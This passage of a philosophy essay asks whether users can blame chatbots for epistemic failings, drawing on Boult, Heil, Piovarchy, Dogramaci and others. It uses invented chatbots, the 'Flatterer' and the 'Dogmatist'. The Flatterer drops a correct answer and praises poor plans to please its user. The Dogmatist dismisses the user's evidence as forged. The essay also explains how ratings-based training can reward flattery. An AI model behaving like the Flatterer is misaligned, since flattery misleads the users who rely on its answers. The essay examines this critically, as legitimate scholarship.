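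The recipe seems to apply to users and chatbots. Users ask chatbots for information and defer to many of the answers. They expect the answers to be accurate, and expect a chatbot to change an answer when they give it a reason, not when they just sound displeased. The Flatterer falls short of these expectations when it abandons the correct figure of eight months. Its user may judge it spineless and stop trusting its opinion of business plans, while still letting it correct their spelling. In Boult's terms, the user has narrowed the range of their trust in response to judging that the chatbot fell short.

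None of this requires the user to feel resentment, a requirement that was an obstacle for the emotional accounts. Boult's thin notion of trust also seems to apply easily, since people can be confident that a chatbot is reliable and be willing to rely on it. Goldberg's argument appears to apply too. If it is rational for people to consult chatbots, and consulting them makes sense only when people expect decent answers, then people seem entitled to expect decent answers. And if a shopper can blame a cashier by trusting him slightly less, it would be odd to deny that a user can blame a chatbot by trusting it far less.

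On Boult's account, not every loss of confidence is blame. A user who routinely checks a chatbot's sums is like the mother with her backup care, and one who concludes that a chatbot lacks recent data has only learned its limits. But some users surely judge that a chatbot has let them down, and trust it less as a result. On this account, they are blaming it, or at least doing something with the form of blame. That leaves open whether the chatbot is an apt target.

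### Whether the relationship must be mutual

Two of the four clauses in Boult's ideal concern the other party's intentions and expectations, and a chatbot may have neither. But actual relationships often fall short of the ideal. Boult suggests that Dwight himself may lack the intention to meet epistemic standards, and on Boult's account this lack is part of what is wrong with Dwight. So a missing intention can't be enough to put someone outside the relationship.

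Dwight's lack of the intention can impair a relationship because he is capable of having it. A sundial also lacks the intention, but it has no such capacity, so its lack impairs no relationship. Boult describes an epistemic agent as someone "capable of concern for the epistemic justifiability of their actions and attitudes". A chatbot would need this capacity to be a member of the epistemic relationship. It can give reasons for its answers on request, but anyone who extends the account to chatbots would have to show that this involves concern for whether the answers are justified.

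Boult's unusual cases show that membership takes more than agency. Strangers belong to the general relationship. Robinson Crusoe, if he is completely and permanently cut off, takes no active part in it, because nobody will ever rely on his word. Boult thinks people can judge Crusoe epistemically blameworthy, since his bad thinking would impair the relationship if he took a more active part in it, but can't actually blame him. He says something similar about people in the distant past, though he allows that they might be open to a weaker, more detached kind of blame. A chatbot is the reverse of Crusoe, because its users rely on it all the time but it is unclear whether it is an agent.

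Groups are harder to place. Boult discusses professional and institutional relationships but treats people as the members, which doesn't make a company itself a member. Children might be a more promising model for chatbots, although children will grow into fuller members of the relationship and chatbots may not. Scanlon holds that adults have an unequal, "tutelary" relationship with children, in which a child's limited understanding changes the significance of what the child does. There are limits to how unequal a relationship can be, though. Scanlon also suggests that psychopaths may not be candidates for the moral relationship, and Piovarchy finds it plausible that some people are too impaired to take part in the general epistemic one.

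On Boult's account, full membership would also mean that a user who stubbornly disbelieved an accurate chatbot was failing the chatbot. Boult thinks that members owe each other trust, and that one member can blame another for refusing, without good reason, to take their word. But the user, though perhaps foolish, does not seem to have let the chatbot down in any way that it could hold against them.

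A defender could avoid the odd consequence by retreating to a narrower relationship in which users owe chatbots nothing. Boult mentions the relationship between producers and consumers of media as one possible specialised kind, and perhaps a similar one holds between chatbots and their users. But media producers are people who can recognise what their audience expects of them. Even in the narrower relationship, the chatbot would still have to be capable of owing its users something.

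### Whether users demand accuracy or only predict it

Users make predictions about chatbots and can be surprised by a wrong answer, but the account also requires them to have normative expectations of chatbots. Heil notes that Brown has questioned whether even people's general expectations of one another are more than predictive, and that Boult responds to her in the book.

The doubt is stronger for chatbots because people already rely on thermometers without demanding anything of them. Someone could likewise treat each chatbot answer as a reading with a known error rate and still find the chatbot very useful. If the practice of consulting chatbots could continue with users only predicting how accurate the answers will be, Goldberg's argument would not entitle them to demand anything more.

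A defender might reply that people could treat strangers' directions the same way, so the objection would also threaten Boult's account of humans. This is a fair reply to Goldberg's argument. But a stranger can at least understand that someone is counting on them and take more care because of it. Part of the dispute is whether a chatbot can do this or only produces different text when the user's message changes.

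Users' expectations sometimes go beyond their predictions. A user who has learned that the Flatterer praises every plan will predict more praise, but may still think it ought to stop. But a normative expectation *about* a thing need not be a demand *on* that thing. Train passengers are entitled to expect the station clock to be right, and if it is wrong they can complain to the railway company. Similarly, a user could be entitled to accurate answers from a chatbot because its developer owes the user accuracy. The case for including chatbots is weakest here, because Goldberg's argument, even if it succeeds, doesn't establish who owes users what they are entitled to expect.

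Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, but that people engage with them through a kind of make-believe in which they have meaning. People can still gain knowledge from the outputs, much as they do from scientific instruments. If this view is extended to blame, users who tell a chatbot to be more careful are making a demand within the fiction, while outside it they are relying on an instrument. That would explain why people talk as if chatbots owed them accuracy. This account fits playful users better than sincerely indignant ones, who would have to be pretending without realising it.

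### Whether a chatbot's failing has meaning

In Scanlon's theory, blame responds to an action's meaning, which is the significance that others have reason to give it in light of the agent's reasons and their own relation to the agent. Piovarchy illustrates this with a friend who promises to help him move house and then falls into a coma. Piovarchy has to change his plans, but the friend's absence has no bearing on the friendship, so he has no reason to blame anyone. A thief's action, by contrast, shows that he puts his own interests above the owner's.

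Critics point out that people also lower their trust in those who have an excuse. Boult replies that culpable failings differ in meaning, because they reveal something bad about how the agent regards their epistemic relations with others. For example, believing a tabloid reveals gullibility, but not if someone has slipped a gullibility pill into the believer's coffee. Heil argues that such meaning is neither necessary nor sufficient for epistemic blameworthiness.

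The human adviser who gives in when his client frowns reveals how he regards the client. The Flatterer's change reveals at least a tendency, which other users will probably encounter too. In his reply to Smartt, Boult says that people who impair an epistemic relationship show themselves prone to fail culpably in a wide range of circumstances. The Flatterer may well be prone to fail that widely, but whether it fails *culpably* is the question in dispute. A clock that runs slow in cold weather also has a tendency to fail, but that tendency isn't evidence of how the clock regards anyone.

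Piovarchy doubts that the appeal to meaning works for most human beliefs either. A bad belief about whether all swans are white usually reveals only what the person thinks about swans and the evidence. Most people who believe badly are trying to get things right, and many don't notice that anything is wrong. If people are epistemically blameworthy only when their failings reveal a bad attitude towards others, almost nobody will be blameworthy. A chatbot's lack of such an attitude would then be no special reason to exempt it, but only because the criterion would exempt nearly everyone.

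Piovarchy also argues that if Boult relies on a separate theory of culpability to avoid this result, the idea of a relationship adds little. Boult could answer that it still explains what people are doing when they blame. But his account would then explain how users respond to a chatbot, while the separate theory would determine whether the chatbot is culpable.

Piovarchy allows a possible exception for motivated reasoning, in which what people care about affects what they believe. As with resentment, this makes flattery a better candidate than dogmatism about the date. But the Flatterer's answer would have meaning in Boult's sense only if the chatbot cared about being liked.

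The Dogmatist's failing looks more personal when it dismisses the user's headlines as forgeries. Boult thinks refusing without good reason to trust someone can itself be epistemically blameworthy. He borrows an example from Miranda Fricker, in which Herbert ignores what Marge tells him because he thinks women are irrational. In the book, Boult argues that expecting too little of a speaker can be blameworthy even where unjust social structures have produced misleading evidence about people like her. Brown (2025), in *Boult on normative expectations and testimonial injustice*, asks whether this wrong is specifically epistemic and whether Boult's view would make victims of oppression blameworthy for their own deficient expectations.

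Brown's first question arises for the Dogmatist too, although she doesn't discuss chatbots. A person who dismissed someone's evidence as forged would insult them, and a complaint about an insult sounds at least partly moral. But Herbert has a low opinion of Marge, whereas it isn't clear that the Dogmatist has any opinion of its user. If it has none, the user has received a bad answer but hasn't been insulted.

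There may be another way to defend the extension. Buckley (2025), in *On the Relevance of Self-Disclosure for Epistemic Responsibility*, argues that people can be epistemically responsible for a failing even if it discloses nothing objectionable about their "doxastic self", roughly the self as a believer. If the same were true of chatbots, the Flatterer wouldn't need to reveal a bad attitude towards its users to be responsible for its wrong answer. But anyone who thinks it is an apt target of blame would still have to say what else makes the wrong answer its own fault, and not just a fault in how it works.

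## Withdrawn trust as precaution

The epistemologist Daniel Greco imagines learning that his senile mother has sent a lot of money to an emailer who claimed to be a Nigerian prince and promised to repay her a hundredfold. Because of her senility, he probably wouldn't blame her for believing the emailer. But he would take her judgement less seriously afterwards, and if she told him about a promising investment, he would check it himself. Heil, who quotes the case, argues that people withdraw trust to protect themselves and others from unreliable sources, and that this is not a form of blame.

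In *Scepticism about Epistemic Blame*, Smartt quotes another example from Greco. A friend who generally seems credible tells Greco that zinc shortens colds, and he believes her. Then he learns that she has taken up homeopathy, and he wonders whether to reconsider his belief about zinc. Greco offers this as a case of epistemic blame. But he treats the friend much as he treats his mother, since he no longer simply takes either one's word on certain subjects. If he blames only one of them, the loss of trust can't be what distinguishes the two cases.

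### The objection from excused believers

Smartt uses cases like the mother's to object to Boult's view that people blame others epistemically by revising their relationship with them. He imagines starting with a sensible level of trust in several people and then learning that they all believe "a lot of nutty things". One is four years old, one grew up in a cult, one drank coffee someone had drugged, and one has a serious cognitive impairment. Smartt would trust them all less and blame none of them. He takes Boult to hold that trusting someone less in response to an epistemic failing is a way of blaming them, which would mean that Smartt blames everyone in the example, including the four-year-old.

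Boult's reply to Smartt, *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification*, corrects this reading. A loss of trust counts as blame only if it also reflects a judgement that the person is blameworthy. Trusting the drugged man less without judging him blameworthy "just amounts to prudence". Boult adds that people in a good epistemic relationship expect one another to avoid epistemic failings *unless they have a legitimate excuse*. On this account, the drugged man hasn't impaired his epistemic relationships in the relevant sense, because his excuse means he hasn't fallen short of what others expect.

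Piovarchy objects to this clause in *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*. Suppose one person holds inconsistent beliefs but has an excuse, while another holds beliefs that the evidence fully supports. Only the first seems to have violated an expectation, though excusably. But if the expectation already allows for excuses, neither person has violated it. Boult has then distinguished excused people from blameworthy ones only by making excused people harder to distinguish from justified ones. Boult could reply that the first person still violates an epistemic norm, even if not an expectation, but that reply is open to Piovarchy's other objection, that the relationship then adds little.

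Another view is that blame responds to flaws of intellectual character, which the drugged man's beliefs don't reveal. Boult's reply attributes a view like this to Sebastian Schmidt. Piovarchy doubts that character correctly separates the blameworthy from the excused. Einstein would be blameworthy for falling for an obvious scam, despite his record, whereas a brainwashed person may have bad intellectual habits and still have an excuse. The view also risks circularity, because many philosophers hold that a trait is an epistemic vice only if people are blameworthy for it.

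### The model from criminal law

Smartt's cases show at most that people sometimes withdraw trust without blaming. Heil makes the stronger claim that withdrawing trust is not part of blame even when the target is culpable, and he takes his model from the law. Greco had already compared believers who have an excuse, and so escape blame, to insane offenders, who don't go to jail but may go to an institution (quoted in van Loon 2023, *The Grounds of Excuses*).

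Heil develops the comparison using the German criminal code, which provides for both punishment and non-punitive measures in response to unlawful conduct. Punishment requires culpability and expresses a negative evaluation of the offender. Non-punitive measures do neither, and mainly aim to prevent the same person from offending again and sometimes also to rehabilitate them.

For example, a court may commit a man to a psychiatric hospital if severe hallucinations have led him to assault people and are likely to lead him to commit further serious crimes. This measure applies only to people who are not fully culpable. A driver can lose his licence whether or not he is culpable, either for a medical condition or for illegal street racing. The street racer may also be punished for what he did, but taking away his licence protects other people from what he is likely to do next.

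A preventive measure can look much like a punishment. Germany detains some repeat offenders after their sentences because they remain dangerous, and it used to hold them in conditions similar to prison. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights objected that this made the detention resemble punishment, and in 2011 Germany's constitutional court told the legislature to make the detention suitably different from imprisonment.

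Heil extracts five features of non-punitive measures and argues that withdrawals of trust share them:

- They respond to unlawful conduct. Withdrawals of trust respond to epistemic failings, which for Heil include bad reasoning and "improper epistemic functioning" as well as bad beliefs.
- They have consequences that people ordinarily find unpleasant. People don't like it when others stop taking their word, either.
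- They don't generally presuppose culpability. Greco's mother loses trust, and so does the man who consults a fortune-teller before buying stocks, though only he is culpable.
- They are appropriate only if further offences are likely and serious enough, and only for as long as that remains true. Similarly, people shouldn't stop trusting someone over an isolated mistake. If Barney is driving through an area full of fake barns, his passengers should doubt what he says about barns until he leaves it.
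- They sometimes include rehabilitation. The fortune-teller's client might benefit from a colleague's curiosity about why he consults her only on stocks, or from a lesson on market cycles.

On this account, withdrawing trust protects what Heil calls the epistemic commons, the information a community shares. People share information by trusting one another, so distrusting an unreliable informant stops bad beliefs from spreading.

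One objection is that people also withdraw trust from beliefs that someone formed long ago, which looks more like judging the past than taking a precaution. Heil replies that people have to maintain their beliefs. If the fortune-teller's client has long been sure that Boeing's shares are about to rise and keeps dismissing contrary evidence, each dismissal is a new failing, and his colleagues can expect more of them. A simpler answer is that an old belief can still mislead the next person who hears it.

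### Whether the match settles the matter

Boult already accepts that withdrawing trust without judging the target blameworthy is mere prudence. When someone does make that judgement, Boult thinks the withdrawal is part of the blame, while Heil thinks it only accompanies the blame, as the street racer's lost licence accompanies his punishment.

The five shared features support Heil, but they don't settle the question. A host who leaves a quarrelsome cousin off a guest list could be taking a precaution against another scene or snubbing the cousin, and the omission might have all five features either way. Whether it is a snub depends on the host's reasons, and Boult could say the same about withdrawn trust. Heil's better argument is that his account gives one explanation for all the cases. People distrust both Greco's mother and the fortune-teller's client because both are likely to be wrong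 again.

Heil suggests that people may still respond to culpable failings by expressing disapproval, for instance by calling a belief irrational, and he leaves open whether to call this blame. But he thinks Boult's account of epistemic blame looks "fairly anemic" without withdrawn trust.

### Relying less without trusting less

According to Heil, Boult and Schmidt have suggested that people might rely less on someone who has an excuse without trusting them less. Boult's reply to Smartt mentions that this may be because genuine withdrawals of trust are interpersonal in a way that the failings of excused people are not. Heil calls the proposal a nonstarter because, on the orthodox view, trust includes reliance, so anyone who becomes less willing to rely on a person also becomes less willing to trust them.

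Heil's answer is persuasive, but it doesn't distinguish no longer relying on a source from no longer expecting it to take due care. A colleague of the fortune-teller's client can stop relying on the client's stock tips and still think the client ought to know better. Greco has likewise lost trust in his mother and stopped relying on her, but if she is senile enough, he may no longer expect due care from her at all.

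Keeping the expectation isn't enough for blame, since people can still expect the drugged man to think carefully in general without blaming him for today's beliefs. But it seems necessary, because someone who never expected a source to take care can only withdraw reliance.

### Failings that reveal nothing

Suppose a person who blames and a person who is only being careful withdraw exactly the same amount of trust, with the same results. In *Epistemic Blame as Relationship Modification*, Boult considers whether they really differ. He again appeals to the "meaning" of a failing, or what it reveals about how someone regards their epistemic relations with others. He also thinks the results will usually differ, because a dogmatist is likely to go wrong on many topics, whereas the effects of a drug are more limited. But he admits that people with permanent cognitive impairments may go wrong at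 least as systematically as culpable people, so in their case he has to rely on meaning alone.

Heil objects that Boult's view seems to make it fitting to blame someone who hasn't yet failed. If the fault lies in how a person regards other people, a brain scan might reveal it before he has formed any belief badly. Heil compares him to a man who is disposed to steal but never does, whom people might call a potential thief but not a thief.

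Heil also tests two ways of understanding "meaning". The first is that a culpable failing involves a bad intention, as when someone deliberately takes a pill that makes him reason hastily. Heil's counterexample is Caleb, who always wants to believe the opposite of what others believe. Caleb's senses work so well that he usually ends up with true beliefs anyway. One day he unknowingly enters a highly deceptive environment and forms many false beliefs. Heil thinks Caleb has an excuse despite his bad intention. This seems right, but the example is not decisive, because the intention didn't cause the mistakes. Boult could say that a failing has the relevant meaning only if it comes from the bad intention.

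The second possibility is that a culpable failing reveals a bad attitude or character, whatever the person intended. Heil's example is Alfred, who is on his first day volunteering at a soup kitchen. He has to find out what the guests need and tell the workers in the back. The crowd unexpectedly sends him into an overwhelming panic, which makes him so distrustful that he often doesn't believe the guests and reports that they need far less than they do. Alfred's mistakes come from his distrust, but his panic excuses him. Boult could reply that distrust caused by panic doesn't show how Alfred really regards the guests. That is plausible, but it assumes that panic can excuse people, and meaning was supposed to explain why some people have an excuse.

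Heil also argues that someone can be blameworthy for a slip that needn't reflect any lack of care. In Heil's example, a person clumsily drops a pile of newspapers, picks up the wrong one and forms a false belief about today's winning lottery numbers. Some readers may find even mild blame harsh here, but Heil points out that people regularly hold one another blameworthy for slips, and that Boult himself seems to accept that stupid mistakes can be blameworthy.

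### Applying the account to chatbots

Heil writes about people, but most of his account applies easily to chatbots. A user can regard the Flatterer's praise for the business plan as poor epistemic functioning without deciding whether the chatbot believes the plan is good. The user can also distrust it without thinking it culpable, as long as they think it likely to flatter again. Users can limit their distrust to what a chatbot does badly, since the Dogmatist, for example, may still translate letters well. If its developers gave it a reliable clock and it used the clock properly, users would have less reason to doubt what it says about the date.

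The unpleasantness of withdrawn trust carries over least well to artificial systems. Cardiff University's post on epistemic blame lists withdrawn trust, disappointment and criticism among the burdens of being blamed, and describes them as potentially unpleasant, but only up to a point. If the Flatterer feels nothing, it doesn't bear this burden. Heil thinks that withdrawals of trust should be proportionate, because the community's interest in good information has to outweigh the individual's interest in being someone others can trust, so an isolated failing isn't a good enough reason to distrust an ordinary person.

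If a chatbot has no such interest, users don't have to be fair to it. They can distrust it after one bad answer, or before it has answered anything, as a cook might test a new oven thermometer before using it. Too much distrust would mainly hurt the users, who would miss out on good answers, and perhaps the company that made the chatbot. Distrusting a chatbot would then be even milder than a non-punitive measure, since such measures have to be fair to the people they affect.

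The precautionary view also makes it easier to describe cases where users seem to excuse a chatbot. If a search tool gave the Dogmatist a page with the wrong date, its user might say the mistake wasn't the chatbot's fault. Van Loon discusses Paulina Sliwa's view that excuses presuppose responsibility, because someone with an excuse still has something to apologise for. If Sliwa is right, excusing the chatbot would mean admitting it is responsible. On the precautionary view, the user has only learned where the mistake came from, which helps predict whether the chatbot will make it again.

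### A worked example

An invented example shows how precaution can justify withdrawing trust without any appeal to blame. Suppose that the Flatterer agrees with 95% of the true claims users put to it and 80% of the false ones. A user thinks a claim about the local demand for meal deliveries is as likely to be true as false. If the Flatterer agrees with the claim, the user's confidence in it should rise only from 50% to about 54%.

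If 100 of 200 claims like this one are true and 100 are false, the Flatterer agrees with 95 of the true ones and 80 of the false ones, or 175 in all. About 54% of the claims it agrees with are therefore true (95 out of 175). The user started at 50%, so they have learned very little from its agreement. A better adviser also agrees with 95% of true claims, but with only 10% of false ones. When this adviser agrees, the claim is true in 95 cases out of 105, or about 90%.

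In general, if a source agrees with a proportion *a* of true claims and a proportion *b* of false ones, its agreement should move someone's confidence in a claim from 50% to *a* / (*a* + *b*). The size of that change depends on the ratio of *a* to *b*, which is 9.5 for the better adviser and only about 1.2 for the Flatterer. About thirteen advisers like the Flatterer, each judging independently, would have to agree to match the agreement of one good adviser. Asking the Flatterer thirteen times wouldn't work, because it would probably flatter the user each time for the same reason.

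The Flatterer's criticism is more informative than its praise. It disagrees with 5 of the 100 true claims and 20 of the 100 false ones. Only 5 of the 25 claims it disputes are therefore true, so an objection should lower the user's confidence from 50% to 20%. If the Dogmatist would repeat its first answer about the date whether that answer was right or wrong, *a* and *b* are equal, and the repetition should not change the user's confidence.

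The arithmetic alone justifies discounting the Flatterer's agreement, regardless of why the Flatterer agrees so readily. A vain consultant, Greco's mother or a badly designed questionnaire with the same two rates would also move the user to 54%. Culpability could matter only as evidence for a better estimate of the rates. For example, someone who learned that the consultant flattered clients to keep their business might expect him to be even less reliable when a large fee was at stake.

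### What would turn the discount into blame

On Boult's account, a user who discounts the Flatterer's answers blames it only if the discount reflects a judgement that the Flatterer is blameworthy. The discount alone doesn't reveal this judgement, since a user who thought the Flatterer blameless should discount them just as much, but the judgement might show up in other ways.

Suppose the user learns that the Flatterer agrees so readily because its developers trained it on ratings from people who liked agreement. This doesn't change the two rates, so the discount should stay the same. If the user becomes less angry, the anger was probably a response to apparent fault and not just to unreliability. This kind of test separates blame from precaution fairly well, because it changes what the user thinks about fault but not what the user should predict.

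The size of the discount is weaker evidence. A user who ignored even the Flatterer's objections would be discarding useful information, perhaps to punish the chatbot, or perhaps because they had misjudged how informative the objections were. If the developers retrained the chatbot until it agreed with only 10% of false claims, a user who still refused to listen might be holding a grudge, or might reasonably doubt the developers' tests.

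We can explain most of people's responses to unreliable chatbots, such as checking their answers or no longer asking about certain subjects, without supposing that people blame them. Even a rebuke can be practical, since telling a chatbot that it is wrong may improve its next reply. Demanding an apology is harder to explain as a precaution. The Flatterer has already apologised for a correct answer, so another apology would be almost no evidence that it had made a mistake.

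The clearest sign of blame would be a user who already had the right answer and had no more questions, but stayed to tell the chatbot that it should have known better. This user might only be venting, as people do at printers. If the reproach is sincere, the user has probably judged the chatbot culpable, but that judgement could be mistaken. Greco could sincerely blame his mother over the Nigerian prince, for example, and her senility would still excuse her.

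## Blame justified by its effects

Blaming Greco's mother would be unfair, because it would hurt someone who couldn't help her mistake. Blaming a chatbot may hurt nobody, and if it also does some good, there could be a point to it even if the chatbot isn't blameworthy. Altehenger and Menges defend this position for AI systems in general. They discuss moral blame for harmful conduct, and their main example is a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over the safety of pedestrians.

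They argue from the premises that blaming has several valuable functions and that people have some reason to extend it to a new kind of target if it would still fulfil enough of them. They use "valuable function" to mean only a good effect. They take no position on what blame is, so it could be open anger, silent resentment or calmly unfriending someone online.

### What blame does for people

Some people value blame because it gives the guilty what they deserve. Altehenger and Menges reject this function. They deny that harming a guilty person is good in itself, and they doubt that blame could harm an AI system anyway. Blame would have to cause the system pain, frustrate its desires, set back its interests or make its life worse. They think current systems probably feel nothing, and although they are happy to grant that such systems have desires, they see no reason to think that blame generally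 frustrates them. (A chatbot trained to give answers that people like is perhaps the likeliest exception, if it has desires at all.)

Blame also changes behaviour, and they describe two ways it could change a machine's. The system could pass reproaches on to a human supervisor, who would reprogram it if they were valid. Or it could learn from reproaches directly, after training on a large database of blame. They expect technical difficulties but no obstacle in principle. A machine might even respond to blame better than people do, since it wouldn't give in to temptation after learning its lesson, and a well-programmed one wouldn't blame somebody else.

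Blaming a person can start a conversation in which they explain, justify or apologise for what they did. In 2024, Altehenger and Menges doubted that AI systems could take part in such a conversation, because even systems like ChatGPT couldn't explain how they reached their decisions. Chatbots now often give long accounts of their reasoning, though these may be fluent but inaccurate. The argument doesn't require the AI system to take part, however. People learn from discussing the wrongs of long-dead slaveholders, and pedestrians can likewise learn from discussing among themselves what the car did.

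Protest doesn't need the target's cooperation either. Pedestrians who object to the car's priorities are standing up for their own safety, whether or not the car understands them. Blame also signals what the blamer cares about. People who snap at a colleague for telling a racist joke show the victim that she has an ally, and show everyone else that they oppose racism. Such reactions are informative because they are almost automatic and therefore hard to fake.

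The last function is managing relationships. Altehenger and Menges imagine that Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, draws up the staff plan carelessly, and his employer gives the job to someone else. They then replace Stevens with an AI system that neglects the staff plan to search the internet for deals. Its users would stop relying on it and perhaps order a new one. This function is the least convincing of those listed, because people also replace slow clocks, and replacing either the clock or the AI system could be a precaution rather than blame.

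### What epistemic criticism is for

Some epistemologists also explain criticism of beliefs by its effects. In *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism*, Piovarchy restates his own account, which adapts Manuel Vargas's theory of moral blame. On this account, epistemic blame starts as outside pressure. For example, a boy whose friends tease him for believing every rumour might at first check rumours to avoid the teasing, but after a few years check them because he wants to know whether they are true. He has then internalised the norm, and other people can rely on what he tells them. Piovarchy used to say that blame aims to cultivate this kind of agency. He now prefers to say that it upholds valuable norms, and he justifies it by its benefit to the community rather than to the person blamed.

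Dogramaci (2012), in *Reverse Engineering Epistemic Evaluations*, asks why people bother to call beliefs irrational. He considers Norman, another of BonJour's clairvoyants, whose visions are very reliable although he has no idea that they are. Many people want to call Norman's beliefs irrational, which seems odd if his visions are a good source of truths. Dogramaci explains that people use the word to press one another to form beliefs by the same rules. People who draw the same conclusions from the same evidence can take one another's word without first checking one another's records. Somebody would have to check Norman's visions independently before anyone could rely on them, so a community does better to press everyone towards shared methods.

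Chatbots are a lot like Norman, because nobody can assume that they reach their answers by the rules people use. Developers therefore test them on questions with known answers, which is the laborious checking that shared rules help people avoid. Once a chatbot has passed, calling it irrational adds little. Dogramaci also thinks that criticism changes people's basic rules through the sting of disapproval, not by giving them new evidence, and he says his account wouldn't apply to creatures that criticism can't influence.

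Kauppinen, in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, thinks the proper response to bad believing is neither blame nor mere precaution. His character Speculative Sam announces in the pub that Russia is about to launch a full-scale attack on Ukraine, though he knows no more about it than anyone else there. Sam hasn't done anything morally wrong, so resentment would be out of place, but his friends can still hold him accountable by taking his views on world politics less seriously and letting him notice. Kauppinen thinks this works like a sanction, because people dislike losing credibility and may take more care as a result. He also thinks it is more than self-protection, since people sometimes reveal their distrust even against their own interests, for example when the other person is influential in their profession.

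Heil treats the same loss of trust as a precaution. People can take precautions against anything unreliable, including a chatbot, whereas a sanction needs a target that can respond to it. Kauppinen suggests not keeping a credibility score at all for exempt targets. A sensible user would still track how often a chatbot is wrong, as with a thermometer, but wouldn't feel let down by it.

### One conversation, stored notes and later training

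Suppose the Flatterer's user tells it that it should have stood by its answer of eight months. The Flatterer will probably apologise and return to that answer. But it gave up the right answer in the first place because its user seemed doubtful, and a user who wrongly scolded it for saying eight months could have moved it just as easily. Piovarchy's account requires blame to make its target more responsive to evidence, but here blame changes only what the Flatterer says. The Dogmatist is unlikely to change even its answer when blamed, since the morning's headlines didn't change it.

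Piovarchy argues in *Vice epistemology, norm-maintenance and epistemic evasiveness* that people's readiness to take responsibility for their bad beliefs matters because responses to violations help uphold norms. The Flatterer readily apologises for right answers as well as wrong ones, so its apologies do not support the norm of following the evidence.

Some chatbots keep notes between conversations. The Flatterer might record that this user wants frank criticism and doesn't want it to back down without a reason. The reproach would then have a lasting effect, and this is the closest a single user can come to doing to a chatbot what a parent's reproach does to a child. But the chatbot would go on flattering everyone else, and it would flatter this user again if they deleted the note. It also wouldn't have internalized the pressure to be frank, because it would be frank only when it had a note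 that the user likes frankness. To please them, it might even find fault with a good plan. Nor would the note achieve the coordination Dogramaci describes, since it would bring the chatbot into line with one person, who may have bad methods, rather than with a community.

Ratings that a company uses in later training come closest to cultivating a lasting disposition. But they are a very crude form of criticism, since a thumbs down can mean that an answer was false or only that it was unwelcome. Suppose that 100 people with bad business plans get a candid answer, and 30 give it a thumbs down because they are disappointed. Another 100 get flattery, and only the 10 who notice the mistake in their plans give it a thumbs down. Training on these ratings would favour flattery, even if all 40 complaints were sincere. And if only a successor is trained on the ratings, the criticism changes a different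 system from the one that gave the answers.

Protest and signalling need an audience, which most conversations with chatbots don't have. Stored notes and thumbs-down ratings are usually just as private. A user who posts a screenshot online or complains to a friend does have an audience, and can protest and signal whether or not the chatbot ever changes.

### Blame or engineering

Developers could improve the ratings by asking people to mark only factual errors, or by paying experts to check the answers. These changes would make the feedback more useful and less like blame. Altehenger and Menges themselves say that a system that treats blame as feedback is simply learning. A bug report that the answer changed when the evidence hadn't would be more informative than a reproach, and it wouldn't imply that anything was culpable.

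This is close to Smartt's charge that epistemic blame is idle. Piovarchy's reply may apply to bug reports too, since annoyed users might complain about a chatbot even if they would never fill in a form. But that is mainly a reason for companies to read complaints, not for users to get annoyed.

Signalling is harder to replace. When a manager tells her team that the chatbot had no business changing a correct figure, she shows that she expects them to defend their own figures. Cardiff University's post lists such signalling as one of the two main effects of blame, along with sanctioning the target. But she could make the same point by criticising the answer, without treating the chatbot as culpable. Real anger might be more convincing, but she can't get angry just because anger would be a useful signal, so unless she is already angry with the chatbot, she would have to pretend.

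### Whether usefulness makes blame fit

Philosophers call this a problem about the wrong kind of reason. If someone offers a man $1,000 to be afraid of a kitten, he has a reason to want to be afraid, but the offer doesn't make the kitten any more dangerous. Similarly, the benefits of blaming the Flatterer are not evidence that it is culpable. Kauppinen makes the same point about trust. People might decide to trust a poor informant in the hope of encouraging him to do better, but that hope is the wrong kind of reason to trust him epistemically.

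Altehenger and Menges largely accept this. They say that blame is *fully* appropriate only if its target is blameworthy, and that good effects may make it permissible to blame children without making the blame fitting or deserved. They reply that a main reason not to blame the innocent is that blame harms them, and that this reason doesn't apply if blame can't harm the target. They may be right, but this only removes an objection to blaming chatbots. It doesn't make chatbots apt targets, and Altehenger and Menges don't claim that it does.

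Piovarchy's other reply defends blame between people by using John Rawls's distinction between justifying a practice and justifying an action within it. A state may have a system of punishment in order to deter crime, but a judge punishes a particular thief because he broke the law. Similarly, good effects could justify the practice of epistemic blame, while each person blames others only for culpable failings. Not everyone accepts this kind of theory even for humans. *Beyond the Moral Influence Theory?* argues that Vargas's model has all the defects of the theory it was meant to replace, which justified blame by its influence on behaviour. Even if Piovarchy's reply succeeds, it doesn't help justify blaming chatbots, because the rules of the practice still require a culpable target.

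Someone who justifies blame by its effects could propose new rules that let people blame machines without asking whether the machines are culpable. The law sometimes works like this. In one of Kauppinen's examples, a driver is over the alcohol limit because a reliable friend told him that his drinks were weak. He should still pay the fine, though it wouldn't be fair to resent him. People could adopt a similar practice for chatbots, but it would resemble the fine rather than the resentment, which makes it closer to Heil's non-punitive measures than to blame.

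### Shielding the makers

Blaming a machine could also distract people from whoever built it or chose to use it. In *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Killoran and Park (2026) discuss a lawsuit in which the plaintiffs allege that the insurer UnitedHealth used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made all the decisions. Killoran and Park think that AI systems can't be responsible for harm because they lack intention, moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. They worry that institutions will escape scrutiny by saying that the algorithm decided.

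Altehenger and Menges agree that this is a real danger, and say that people should sometimes blame only the designer or the company. But they think that in some cases nobody else will be blameworthy, and in others the culprit will be out of reach and someone will need to respond at once. If a robot waiter serves white customers first, for example, a bystander may want to show immediate solidarity with the other customers. This reply doesn't help much with the Flatterer, whose user is probably alone and can complain to the company in a few seconds.

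Killoran and Park nevertheless think that institutions should study the blame people direct at AI, because it can help locate failures. When people complain that they don't understand how a system works, it may need to be more transparent. When they complain that they couldn't overrule it, someone may have given it too much authority. And when they condemn what it did as unacceptable, its makers or users may have breached a shared norm. The Dogmatist's user, who can't get the chatbot to accept today's date, might complain of being unable to overrule it.

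On this view, blame can be useful even when it has the wrong target, just as pain in one part of the body can help a doctor find an injury in another. But it helps only if someone investigates, and Killoran and Park expect the investigation to lead to people and institutions. Their argument is a good reason to listen to people who blame machines, but not to blame machines ourselves.

### How people blame machines in an experiment

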